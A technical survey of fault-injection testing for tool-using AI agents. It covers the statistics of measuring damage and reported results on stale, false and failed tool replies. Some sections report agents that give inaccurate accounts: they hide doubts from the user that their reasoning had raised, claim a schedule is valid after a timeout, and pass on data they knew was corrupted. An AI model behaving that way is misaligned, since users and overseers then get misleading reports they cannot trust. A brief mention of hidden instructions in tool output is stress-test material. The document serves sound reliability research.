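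Counting the faults that the injector has sent is therefore not enough. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded. They repeated injections when the rewriting model produced a badly structured fault, and excluded tasks that used no tools from the tests of tool faults. These precautions are sensible, but a correctly inserted fault can still have no influence on what the agent does. Gupta's count of "faults encountered" includes error messages but leaves out altered replies, so it can't show how often an agent received stale data.

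An altered reply may also be internally inconsistent. A flight that leaves Denver at 16:40 and arrives in Chicago at 20:10 takes two and a half hours, because Chicago is an hour ahead. If the injector changed only the departure time to 18:40, the flight would appear to take 30 minutes. A real outdated timetable would contain the old arrival time as well. An agent might notice the short flight time and search again, and the tester would then overestimate the agent's ability to detect stale data. ToolMaze deliberately includes such inconsistencies as a separate type of corruption, but they are unwanted when the tester needs a plausible error.

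MCP makes this mistake easy because a reply can contain the same data twice, once as text and once in a structured form for programs. An injector that changes only one copy may leave the model reading 18:40 while the surrounding program uses 16:40, or the reverse. The pseudocode avoids this by regenerating the text from the altered data. The altered data must also match the tool's declared format. Clients should check this, and those that do may reject a badly formed reply before the model sees it.

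Replay can also mislead the agent when it acts differently than it did in the clean run. In the clean run, the agent moves the customer to flight 318 and then looks up the reservation to confirm it. In the faulted run, it chooses flight 212 instead. The cache has no result for that change, so the injector sends it to the real tool. If the injector then answered the final lookup from the cache, the agent would see flight 318 and might try to repair a booking that had gone as it intended.

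AgentCheck's switch to live calls is meant to prevent this, although the published pseudocode covers only cached calls. Live calls don't solve the whole problem, because the clean run changed the reservation and the database already contains flight 318 when the faulted run begins. But the agent has read a cached reply that still lists the morning flight. When it makes its change, the airline may calculate the fare difference from the wrong flight.

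Mazumder and Lia advise using servers that only read data, or sandboxes, which are isolated copies where changes do no damage. With a sandbox, the tester still has to restore the original database before the faulted run and include any changes the agent made before the fault. ToolMaze avoids this problem by simulating all 270 of its tools, some of which keep track of earlier actions. For example, a calendar tool stops offering a time once the agent has booked it. Someone had to write each simulation by hand, and a developer who wants to test an agent on a real airline's system would have to do the same for that system's tools.

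## How is the damage measured, and how many runs does it take?

The simplest measure of a fault's damage is the drop in success rate. Testers run the same tasks with and without the fault and subtract one success rate from the other:

*D* = *S*₀ − *S*₁

Here *S*₀ is the share of clean runs that end correctly and *S*₁ is the share of faulted runs that do. If the flight agent books the right flight in 90% of clean runs and in 70% of runs with the stale departure time, the drop is 20 percentage points.

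The drop counts all failures equally. One agent may put the customer on the 16:40 flight, while another stops and explains that it couldn't confirm the time. Both runs count as failures, although the first does far more harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves rule violations and their severity out of its overall score, because an average would hide rare but serious cases.

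For faults, they use the ratio of the faulted rate to the clean rate, *S*₁/*S*₀, capped at 1. The ratio reflects that a loss of 20 points matters more to an agent that starts at 30% than to one that starts at 90%. But the cap introduces a bias. When a fault has no effect, chance alone will put the faulted rate above the clean rate about half the time. The cap lowers those ratios to 1 and leaves the ratios below 1 unchanged, so the average over many agents falls below 1 even for a harmless fault.

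### Faulted runs that contain no fault

If each call has a 5% chance of a fault, a run of 20 calls has at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The other 36% of runs have no faults, and counting them as "faulted" makes the measured drop in performance smaller. A drop of 10 points over all runs would mean a drop of about 16 points in the runs that had a fault, assuming both groups would otherwise have done equally well.

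Comparing only the runs that had a fault with the clean runs is often misleading. An agent that struggles with a task tends to make more calls, so it is more likely to encounter a fault and was more likely to fail anyway. It is safer to compare all runs with fault injection turned on with all clean runs, and to report the number of runs that had a fault alongside the drop in success rate.

Dilution may explain much of one reassuring result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a fault rate of 20% per call. Most scored close to the maximum, and the researchers concluded that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. But in their published pseudocode, the injector itself retries each faulted call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which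 happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. At that rate, the agent would see a fault in only 35% of 20-call runs, so scores would have been fairly high even if the models handled faults badly.

### The chance that every run succeeds

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task that succeeds with probability *ρ*, this is *ρ*ᵏ. Three agents with the same average can have very different values:

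| Agent | One run | Two in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and half the time on the others | 75% | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| Succeeds three times out of four on every task | 75% | 56.3% | 23.7% |

Real agents succeed more reliably on some tasks than on others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. An agent based on DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of runs, and its pass^5, the probability that five runs of the same task all succeed, was 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

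Testers estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes as the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. This share is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *c*. The estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than *k* successes, so with five runs and *k* = 5, a task that succeeds four times scores the same as one that never succeeds.

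*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 runs per task and avoids these zeros by reporting (*c*/*n*)ᵏ. But Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this simpler estimate is too high on average. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^2 is 25%, but with two runs per task the simpler estimate averages 37.5%.

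Both estimates require that, between runs, testers reset everything the agent can change, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies. With random injection, the *k* runs also contain different faults, so a low pass^k may result from an inconsistent agent or from one run with an unusually bad fault.

### Recovery and its cost

For ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues measure the recovery rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent recovered, out of those in which it met the fault. The agent counts as recovering if it retries after a transient fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or stops when the fault has made the task impossible.

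This definition of recovery is looser than usual because it ignores the final outcome. An agent that repeats a failed flight search and then books the wrong passenger still counts as recovered. The rate also excludes runs in which the agent went wrong before reaching the fault, so two agents' rates may cover different sets of tasks.

The recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let *c* be the number of calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, and *c*\* the smallest number that would have been enough. A successful run scores 1 − *c*\*/*c* and a failed run scores 1. Zhu and colleagues average these scores over all runs, counting runs that never reached the fault as zero.

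Those zeros can give an agent a better score for failing early. Suppose an agent meets the fault in all 100 of its runs. Half succeed but take eight calls where six would do, for a damage score of 0.25 each, and half fail, for a score of 1, so the average is 0.625. A second agent behaves the same way when it meets the fault, but in 40 of its 100 runs it fails before reaching it. Its average damage is lower, at 0.375, although it completes fewer tasks. Dividing by the number of runs that met the fault would give both agents 0.625.

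### Detection, repair and final success

Jia and colleagues split the process further for MAS-FIRE. They compute three rates for each type of fault:

- Detection rate: tasks in which the system noticed something wrong and responded, divided by all tasks with an injected fault.
- Local repair rate: tasks in which the response corrected the injected fault, divided by tasks with a response.
- Final success rate: tasks that ended correctly, divided by tasks with a response.

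Suppose a system responds to 40 of 100 faults, repairs 32 of those 40, and completes 24 of the 40 tasks in which it responded. Its response rate is 40%, its repair rate is 80% and its completion rate is 60%. The gap between the repair and completion rates shows that a repair can come too late or leave other damage behind. The repair rate excludes the 60 tasks in which the system didn't respond. Some of these may have failed silently, and in others the fault may have been harmless. A system can therefore get a high repair rate by responding only to obvious faults.

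The detection rate can also be misleading because it counts any response, even a useless one. When Jia and colleagues told an agent in MetaGPT to trust another agent's output and then corrupted that output, they recorded a detection rate of 100% and a final success rate of 0%. None of the three rates measures whether an agent adopted or overrode false content, which requires a separate metric.

### The trouble with one clean pass

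MAS-FIRE's main measure, the robustness score, is the number of tasks that succeed with the fault divided by the number that succeeded without it. Leaving out tasks that the system can't do anyway seems fair, but Jia and colleagues ran each task only once without faults, and one success doesn't show that a system can do a task reliably.

The second agent in the table above always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. In a first clean run of 100 tasks, it passes the 50 easy ones and 25 of the uncertain ones, for a total of 75. If it attempts those 75 again without a fault, it passes the 50 easy ones and about half of the 25, which on average is 62.5 out of 75, or 83%. A harmless fault would therefore get a robustness score of 83%, and a tester could mistake ordinary randomness for a 17% loss caused by the fault.

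The agent hasn't become worse. It would also pass about half of the 25 tasks it failed the first time, but the score excludes those tasks.

The size of this error depends on the system. With GPT-5, MetaGPT passed 99% of its clean runs, so its error must be small. Camel, the weakest of the three systems, passed 37.8%. A harmless fault would give Camel a score of about 38% if all its tasks were equally uncertain, but 100% if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. A low robustness score for Camel is therefore hard to interpret or to compare with MetaGPT's.

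A second clean run solves the problem. The tester uses the first run to choose the tasks and the second to measure the agent's score on them without a fault. If that score is 83% and the faulted runs score 70%, the fault accounts for 13 points instead of the 30 implied by a 100% baseline. Alternatively, the tester can keep all the tasks and subtract the faulted score from the clean score.

### How much scores vary without any fault

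Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the 500 programming tasks, using three models and two agent programs. The same agent's best and worst overall scores across ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from their choice of words, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

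By one estimate, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 36. Halving the gap quadruples the number of passes because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Methods that automatically rewrite an agent's program need even more repetitions, since each repetition includes the rewriting. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number at 33 to 181 for a gap of 1.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and at 2 to 6 for a gap of 6.6 points.

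For a single fault, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*S*₀(1 − *S*₀) + *S*₁(1 − *S*₁)] / *D*²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size *D* at the usual 5% significance level, assuming all runs are independent. A drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 clean and 200 faulted runs, while a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680 of each. If only 64% of the faulted runs contain a fault, a true drop of 10 points shows up as 6.4 points, and the number of runs needed rises from about 200 of each to about 430. Injecting the fault at a chosen call therefore takes far fewer runs than waiting for one to occur at random.

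### ReliabilityBench as an example

Gupta describes an agent's reliability as a surface, *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), whose height is the average pass^k when the wording of the request changes with intensity *ε* and the tools fail with intensity *λ*. At *ε* = 0.1, the request contains synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions. Raising *ε* to 0.2 adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. For example, *R*(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance that an agent succeeds twice in a row on reworded requests with unreliable tools.

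The surface doesn't show which kind of fault did the damage, because *λ* = 0.2 covers five kinds. Gupta also measured only a small part of the surface, at three levels of *ε*, two levels of *λ* and *k* = 2. The experiment had 20 tasks and two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures. With two runs per setting, there were 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 runs for each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

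Each combination of model, design and setting has only 40 runs, so one extra failure lowers its success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retry logic explains the gap. Treating the faults as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.81 × 0.19/47 + 0.67 × 0.33/52) ≈ 0.087

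The 13.5-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 31 points. ReAct may well recover more often, but these data aren't enough to show it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several faults may have occurred in the same run or task.

The comparison of fault types is weaker still. Out of 80 runs each, 79 succeeded with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 75 with rate limits and 77 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture and four more than timeouts. The mixture had the same overall fault rate as the other tests, so one would expect about 77.3 successes, the average of the three single types. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that mixed faults partly cancel each other out.

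Some of the published figures are also doubtful. The drops attributed to faults, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, are identical to the drops from rewording. The success rate with both rewording and faults is 84.0%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 80 runs or 40 pairs of runs. The effect of rewording has better support. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, successes fell from 155 to 141 out of 160, a drop of about three standard errors if the runs were independent.

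### Many runs on few tasks

Runs on the same task are not independent evidence about how an agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

where *τ*² is the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and *w* is the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), the randomness within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error is 7.3 points. Anyone who treated the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would get 2.5.

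With a fixed budget, adding tasks therefore reduces the error more than repeating them. For the agent that is certain on half the tasks and uncertain on the rest, 20 tasks with two runs each give a standard error of 7.9 points, while 40 tasks with one run each give 6.8. Estimating pass^k still requires repeats. They are also useful to a developer who cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as the ten requests customers make most often. *τ*² then doesn't contribute to the error, and more runs can make the error as small as the developer likes.

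### Pairing clean and faulted runs

Testers can remove most of the effect of task difficulty by running the same tasks with and without faults. For each task, they subtract the faulted success rate from the clean one, and then average these differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*M*, where *M* is the number of tasks. This calculation counts each task as one observation, however many runs it has.

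Suppose a fault lowers an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points on every task, and the tester uses 20 tasks with five clean and five faulted runs of each. The standard error of the drop is 5.6 points. If the clean and faulted runs used two different sets of 20 tasks, the standard error would be 9.7 points, and one set might be harder. In practice a fault harms some tasks more than others, so the benefit of using the same tasks for both is usually smaller.

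A useful control is a second group of clean runs, in which the injector stays in place but changes nothing. The tester calculates the drop from one clean group to the other. If this is often 5 points, a 5-point drop with the fault is weak evidence that the fault did damage. Testers should also alternate clean and faulted runs, so that a slowdown at the model's provider affects both alike.

Testers who have recorded the model's output, as Xu did, can also pair individual runs. But Xu's 7,513 trials on each operating system reuse only 24 cases. In one comparison, Xu tested whether a set of safeguards stopped an agent from repeating an action after a lost or delayed response. Treating 100 pairs of trials as independent gives a *p*-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. When the pairs are grouped by case, the safeguards do better in eight cases and tie in four, and a simple sign test gives *p* = 0.008, which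 still supports the safeguards but much less strongly. Xu chose the second calculation after seeing the results and offers it only as an illustration.

### When two faults occur together

A compound fault can do more damage than its parts. Write *D*(A) and *D*(B) for the drops that two faults cause separately, and *D*(AB) for the drop when both occur in the same run. Their interaction is

*I* = *D*(AB) − *D*(A) − *D*(B)

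Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs, 80% with a search timeout, 85% with an outdated note in memory and 60% with both. The faults lower success by 10 and 5 points separately and by 30 points together, so the interaction is 15 points. One possible reason is that the agent falls back on its notes when the search fails. The earlier lookup example is an extreme case, because losing either server does no harm but losing both makes every lookup fail.

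Measuring an interaction takes four conditions (clean, fault A, fault B and both faults), and the uncertainty of all four adds up. With 40 independent runs in each, the standard error in this example is 12.4 points, almost as large as the interaction. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 215 runs per condition, or 860 in total. Detecting a 5-point interaction with the same probability would take about 1,850 runs per condition.

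Severe faults make the interaction harder to interpret. If A alone reduces success from 90% to 20% and B alone reduces it to 30%, the separate drops add up to 130 points. The joint drop can't exceed 90, so the interaction is at least 40 points below zero even if the faults don't offset each other. Multiplying the 90% baseline by the proportion of successes that remain under each fault gives a more sensible expected success rate of about 7% (90% × 20/90 × 30/90). Since the two methods can disagree on whether an interaction is positive or negative, testers should publish all four success rates.

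## What do agents do when a tool fails or returns a wrong answer?

Agents handle a tool that visibly breaks much better than one that returns a believable wrong answer. Iannillo reported an early example in 2025, using small tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill. When the tools returned garbled output, the agents still answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs, apparently by ignoring the tool and working out the answer themselves. When the tools returned slightly wrong values, the agents answered correctly in only 20 of 45 runs and gave a wrong answer without comment in 24. Neither fault came with an error message, so the agents had to detect it from the output itself, which is easier when the output is garbled.

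Larger experiments in 2026 found the same contrast in newer models. However, they also found that agents often mishandle faults that come with an error message, and that a careful person would also accept some of the wrong answers that agents accept.

### Success with and without faults

Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks for ToolMaze, 100 at each of four levels of complexity:

- Level 1 is a single chain of tool calls with no alternatives. If a tool breaks permanently, the agent should stop and explain.
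- Level 2 gives at least one step a substitute, which may be a single tool or a short chain.
- Level 3 has a step that the agent can complete by either of two separate chains of tools.
- Level 4 combines several such steps, and a solution takes 11 calls on average.

Every task has a clean version and one version for each of the four kinds of fault. These are the success rates of six of the nine models, under a standard prompt that doesn't mention faults:

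| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
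| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70% of the clean tasks and averaged 31% across the four kinds of fault.

A transient error message barely lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 28 points, even though one more call would have been enough. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, Claude's success rate with this fault rose to 75.5%, so the model could evidently retry but often didn't without the warning.

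Permanent errors were harder to handle, and how much harder depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55% of the level 2 tasks, where it could switch to another tool, but on only 6% of the level 1 tasks, where it had to stop. No model got above 9% on level 1. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the failing agent received the error and still called the later tools. The level 1 scoring is harsh because the standard prompt told agents to complete every sub-task and never mentioned stopping, so an agent that finished whatever it still could was arguably following its instructions.

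With implicit faults, the six models in the table succeeded on only 2% to 12% of the tasks. A language model wrote the false replies under instructions to make them detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a price of −$50, a total of ten for a list of two items, and yen as the currency of Beijing.

The prompt may have made things slightly worse by instructing agents never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. Agents therefore weren't allowed to correct Beijing's currency from memory, but they could still call the tool again, which is all that a transient fault requires.

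### Where the 37% comes from

The headline result of ToolMaze is that recovery falls by "around 37%" when faults are implicit. The figure is in percentage points, and it comes from the runs in which the prompt warned agents about faults. The average recovery rates in those runs were:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap is 53.8 percentage points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones. On average, recovery falls by 37.2 points, from about 60% to 23%.

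The transient column is more informative because the remedy is the same in both rows, which is to call the tool again. The gap between the rows therefore mostly reflects whether the agent realised it should retry. The gap is smaller for permanent faults partly because agents recover from so few of the explicit ones. Models also differ a lot. MiniMax M2.7 recovered from 10% of the implicit transient faults, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recovered from 55%.

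### Does a bigger model cope better?

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. They plotted the clean success rates of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) against the logarithm of model size and fitted a straight line, which rises by 17.85 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The same procedure for the recovery rate gives 4.88 points, and 17.85/4.88 = 3.66.

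This ratio is not very reliable. It is based on six models from four developers, and three of them are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters. Their clean success rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 42.0%. Since a more than tenfold increase in size made no visible difference within this family, the upward slope must come largely from differences between developers, who also differ in their data and training methods. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the recovery slope, which is its denominator. If the true slope were 2.4 points instead of 4.9, the ratio would double.

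The data do support a weaker claim, that success on clean tasks is a poor predictor of success on faulted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest clean success rate of the nine models under the standard prompt, but four others had a higher average success rate once faults were present.

### Admitting a failure is easier than recovering from it

Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of AgentCheck's 12 types of fault. Four types are execution faults: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields. Another four are data quality faults: stale values, contradictions between tools, answers to a different question, and empty results. The last four are security faults, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output.

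The study tested five agents built on four models, all at least a generation old: Gemini 2.5 Flash (in two versions of the surrounding program), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. DeepSeek passed the most scenarios (105 of 120) and Llama the fewest (77). On average, the agents passed 36.8 of the 40 execution scenarios but only 19 of the 40 on data quality, every agent's worst category.

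The execution score is much higher than ToolMaze's results would suggest because AgentCheck's passing criteria are less strict. An agent passes a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent a result, even if it never completes the task. Llama passed only three of ten timeout scenarios. In one that it failed, a schedule-checking tool never responded, and the agent told the user that the schedule was valid.

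DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 29 of AgentCheck's 40 data-quality scenarios but completed only about one in ten ToolMaze tasks with implicit faults. This is partly because AgentCheck gives credit for flagging a suspicious value, while ToolMaze also requires the agent to get a better value and finish the task.

In one of the stale-data scenarios, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The injector replaces the current figure, about 1.43 billion, with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. Both Gemini agents and Llama presented the census count as current, which is a clear mistake because the tool's reply included the year. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave the newer figure.

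Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and call this part of their findings a hypothesis. Small differences between agents mean little, because Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 on the same suite in the baseline for a later experiment. The gap between execution and data-quality faults is far larger than this five-scenario difference.

### How often agents repeat a false answer

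Success rates don't show what an agent did with a false value. It may have believed it, or rejected it and then failed for another reason. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, therefore measured two other rates, on 14 mostly small and medium-sized models:

- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer contains the injected content, out of those in which a tool returned that content.
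- The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model can answer without the tool. A question qualifies if the model gets it right in at least two of three attempts.

The second rate matters because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to trust its tool. In one example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II instead after a search returned falsified results.

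| Tool | What the researchers falsified | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer, wherever it appeared in the results | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | One main claim in a five-sentence summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Every number in the output, by a factor of up to two, with half the signs reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In the search condition, a language model rewrote the results to support one plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and removed the correct answer even from the web addresses. This condition is severe because a second search would return the same false answer, so the agent could resist it only by relying on what it already knew.

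No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong calculations but 67.7% of the wrong search results. Across models, the adoption rate for wrong search results ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Agents adopted wrong answers less often when the answers were less plausible, as Iannillo's results would suggest. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the search results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. It was 36.9% when they contained invented names and absurd numbers or dates. For the code executor, agents adopted 56.3% of wrong results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, so the overall figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the decision to reverse the sign in half of them.

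Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four stronger models, with 90 questions and one attempt at each:

| Model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The test is too small to rank the four models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 14% to 55%. The test does show that the problem wasn't confined to small models, although all four now have successors.

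### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues found that when an agent adopts a false value, it has often noticed that something is wrong. Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones. The researchers then examined the written reasoning of six models. Two of these, both Qwen models, provide their reasoning in full.

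Qwen3 30B adopted a wrong calculation in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73%, but none of the final answers warned the user. For Qwen3 235B the figures were 96% and 64%, with 12 warnings in 173 runs. The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so the share of runs that contained the correct value is better evidence. The other four models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often not even those, so the lower rates for some of them don't show that their full reasoning contained fewer doubts.

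Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning. Two-thirds of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate is 1.5%.

In a similar case from ToolMaze, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data, and the agent recognised this but passed the result to the next tool anyway. For a test to count a fault as handled, the agent's final answer or action therefore has to change. Making extra calls or expressing doubt in its reasoning is not enough.

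Six models adopted the executor's false result in 40.2% of cases on average when it came from the tool, but in only 1.8% when the same result was in the user's message. For search results and summaries, the source made much less difference. The comparison for calculations isn't entirely fair, because the prompt told models with the tool to use it, while models without it presumably did the calculation themselves. Still, it shows that the models could often find the right answer but deferred to the tool.

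### Two wrong tools in one task

Most practical tasks need more than one tool. Yang and colleagues wrote 54 problems in which an agent looks up a literary fact, finds the matching number in a table, and uses it in a calculation. Six models looked up the fact through either a web search or a sub-agent, and did the calculation with a code executor.

With correct tools, average accuracy was 98.4% for search and 98.8% for the sub-agent. When both the fact and the calculation were wrong, these averages fell to 19.8% and 26.2%.

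These drops in accuracy are about what one would expect from two separate errors. With search, agents adopted the false fact in 62.6% of cases and the false calculation in 52.7%. If the two were independent, an agent would avoid both with probability 0.374 × 0.473, or about 18%. The same calculation for the sub-agent gives 23%. Both figures are slightly below the observed accuracy, so there is no sign that one false result made agents more likely to accept the other. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over different models, and one model often didn't call both tools. Yang and colleagues report no condition with only one faulty tool, which rules out calculating the interaction between the two faults directly.

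### Worse than having no tool

Comparing clean and faulted runs shows how much a bad tool hurts an agent's performance, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. To test that, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) added a condition in which the search returned no evidence. In the other two conditions, it returned either the right evidence or unrelated passages. Only the search results changed, while the agent's prompt, available actions and step limit stayed the same.

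Wrong tool output lowered scores much more than missing output, though the models tested were already old at the time. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and answers are scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.8 with good results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with unrelated passages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 under the same conditions. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5 7B solved 83% with a working calculator, 52% without the calculator's feedback and 14% with a faulty calculator.

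Passages on a related topic were almost as harmful as unrelated ones, and Qwen2.5 7B scored only 9.5 with them. Its score recovered to 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches worked. Runs in which the model hedged more in its first step were more likely to fail.

These scores don't measure how often agents believe the passages they get. An agent that gets only unrelated passages may believe one of them, or it may use up its eight steps looking for something better. Some results suggest the second explanation. On FEVER, where the agent only has to choose a label for a claim, Qwen2.5 7B scored 11% with unrelated passages, which is worse than guessing.

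Nor do the results show that agents should avoid tools. That depends on how often the tools are wrong. If a share *x* of runs has bad search results throughout, Qwen2.5 7B does equally well with and without the tool when

44.8(1 − *x*) + 4.7*x* = 22.3

which gives *x* ≈ 56%. For GPT-4o the break-even point is about 21%. A model that knows more has less to gain from searching, so it takes fewer bad runs to cancel the benefit. Even so, a search tool that misleads the agent throughout one run in five would be a very poor one.

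### When trusting a tool is reasonable

An agent that adopts a false value has not necessarily reasoned badly. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. Adoption was 94.7% and override 91.9%. Some of the "known" answers counted in the override rate were probably lucky guesses, since the models had four options and averaged 40% without the document. It makes sense for an agent to defer to a sub-agent that has read the document, and for the flight agent to rely on a tool, since it has no other way to know the departure time of flight 212.

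Search lies in between. For questions whose answers change often, a model's memory may be out of date, so the model should usually prefer the search result. Adoption was higher for these questions (76.6%) than for questions whose answers never change (59.7%). But the override rate was above 50% for both groups, and an agent has no reason to think its knowledge is out of date on a question like the one about Laika.

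Even a model that is good at arithmetic has reason to trust a code executor. Suppose the model gets 94% of calculations right on its own and the executor is wrong once in 1,000. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, they disagree for one of two reasons:

- The model is wrong and the executor is right: 0.06 × 0.999 ≈ 6.0% of calculations.
- The model is right and the executor is wrong: 0.94 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1%.

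The executor is therefore right in about 64 of 65 disagreements. If the executor were wrong one time in ten, the model would be right in almost two-thirds of disagreements. So an agent that has always had reliable tools could be following a sensible rule even if its override rate in this experiment is high.

The rule no longer makes sense when the result is impossible. A positive number raised to any power is positive, so a negative result must be wrong, however reliable the executor usually is. Most of ToolMaze's implicit faults are impossible results like this one.

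An agent can also check the tool before deciding which result to trust. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the injector multiplied every number in the executor's output by the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent could have exposed the fault by asking the executor to print 1 + 1. Checking every result this way would be wasteful, but it is worth doing when a result disagrees with the agent's own calculation. If the disagreement remains, the agent can report both values and say it doesn't know which is right. The Qwen models often wrote down the correct value but reported the wrong one without a warning. They should have mentioned the disagreement, however reliable they assumed the executor to be.

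## What happens when an external service or the environment fails in mid-task?

Suppose the airline charges $60 for the customer's flight change. The agent calls the payment tool and gets a timeout instead of a reply. It can't tell from the timeout whether the request never reached the payment service or the service charged the card and its reply was lost.

An agent changing a customer's flight may not know whether the $60 charge went through. If it retries, it may charge the customer twice. If it assumes the charge went through and changes the flight, the airline may never get its money. If it stops, the customer may have paid for a change that never happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes another mistake, issuing a refund just in case. If the first charge never happened, the airline loses $60.

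When a call to a third-party tool fails partway, the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it. Third-party tools lack the recovery procedure that databases in a shared transaction use to determine later what happened.

### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

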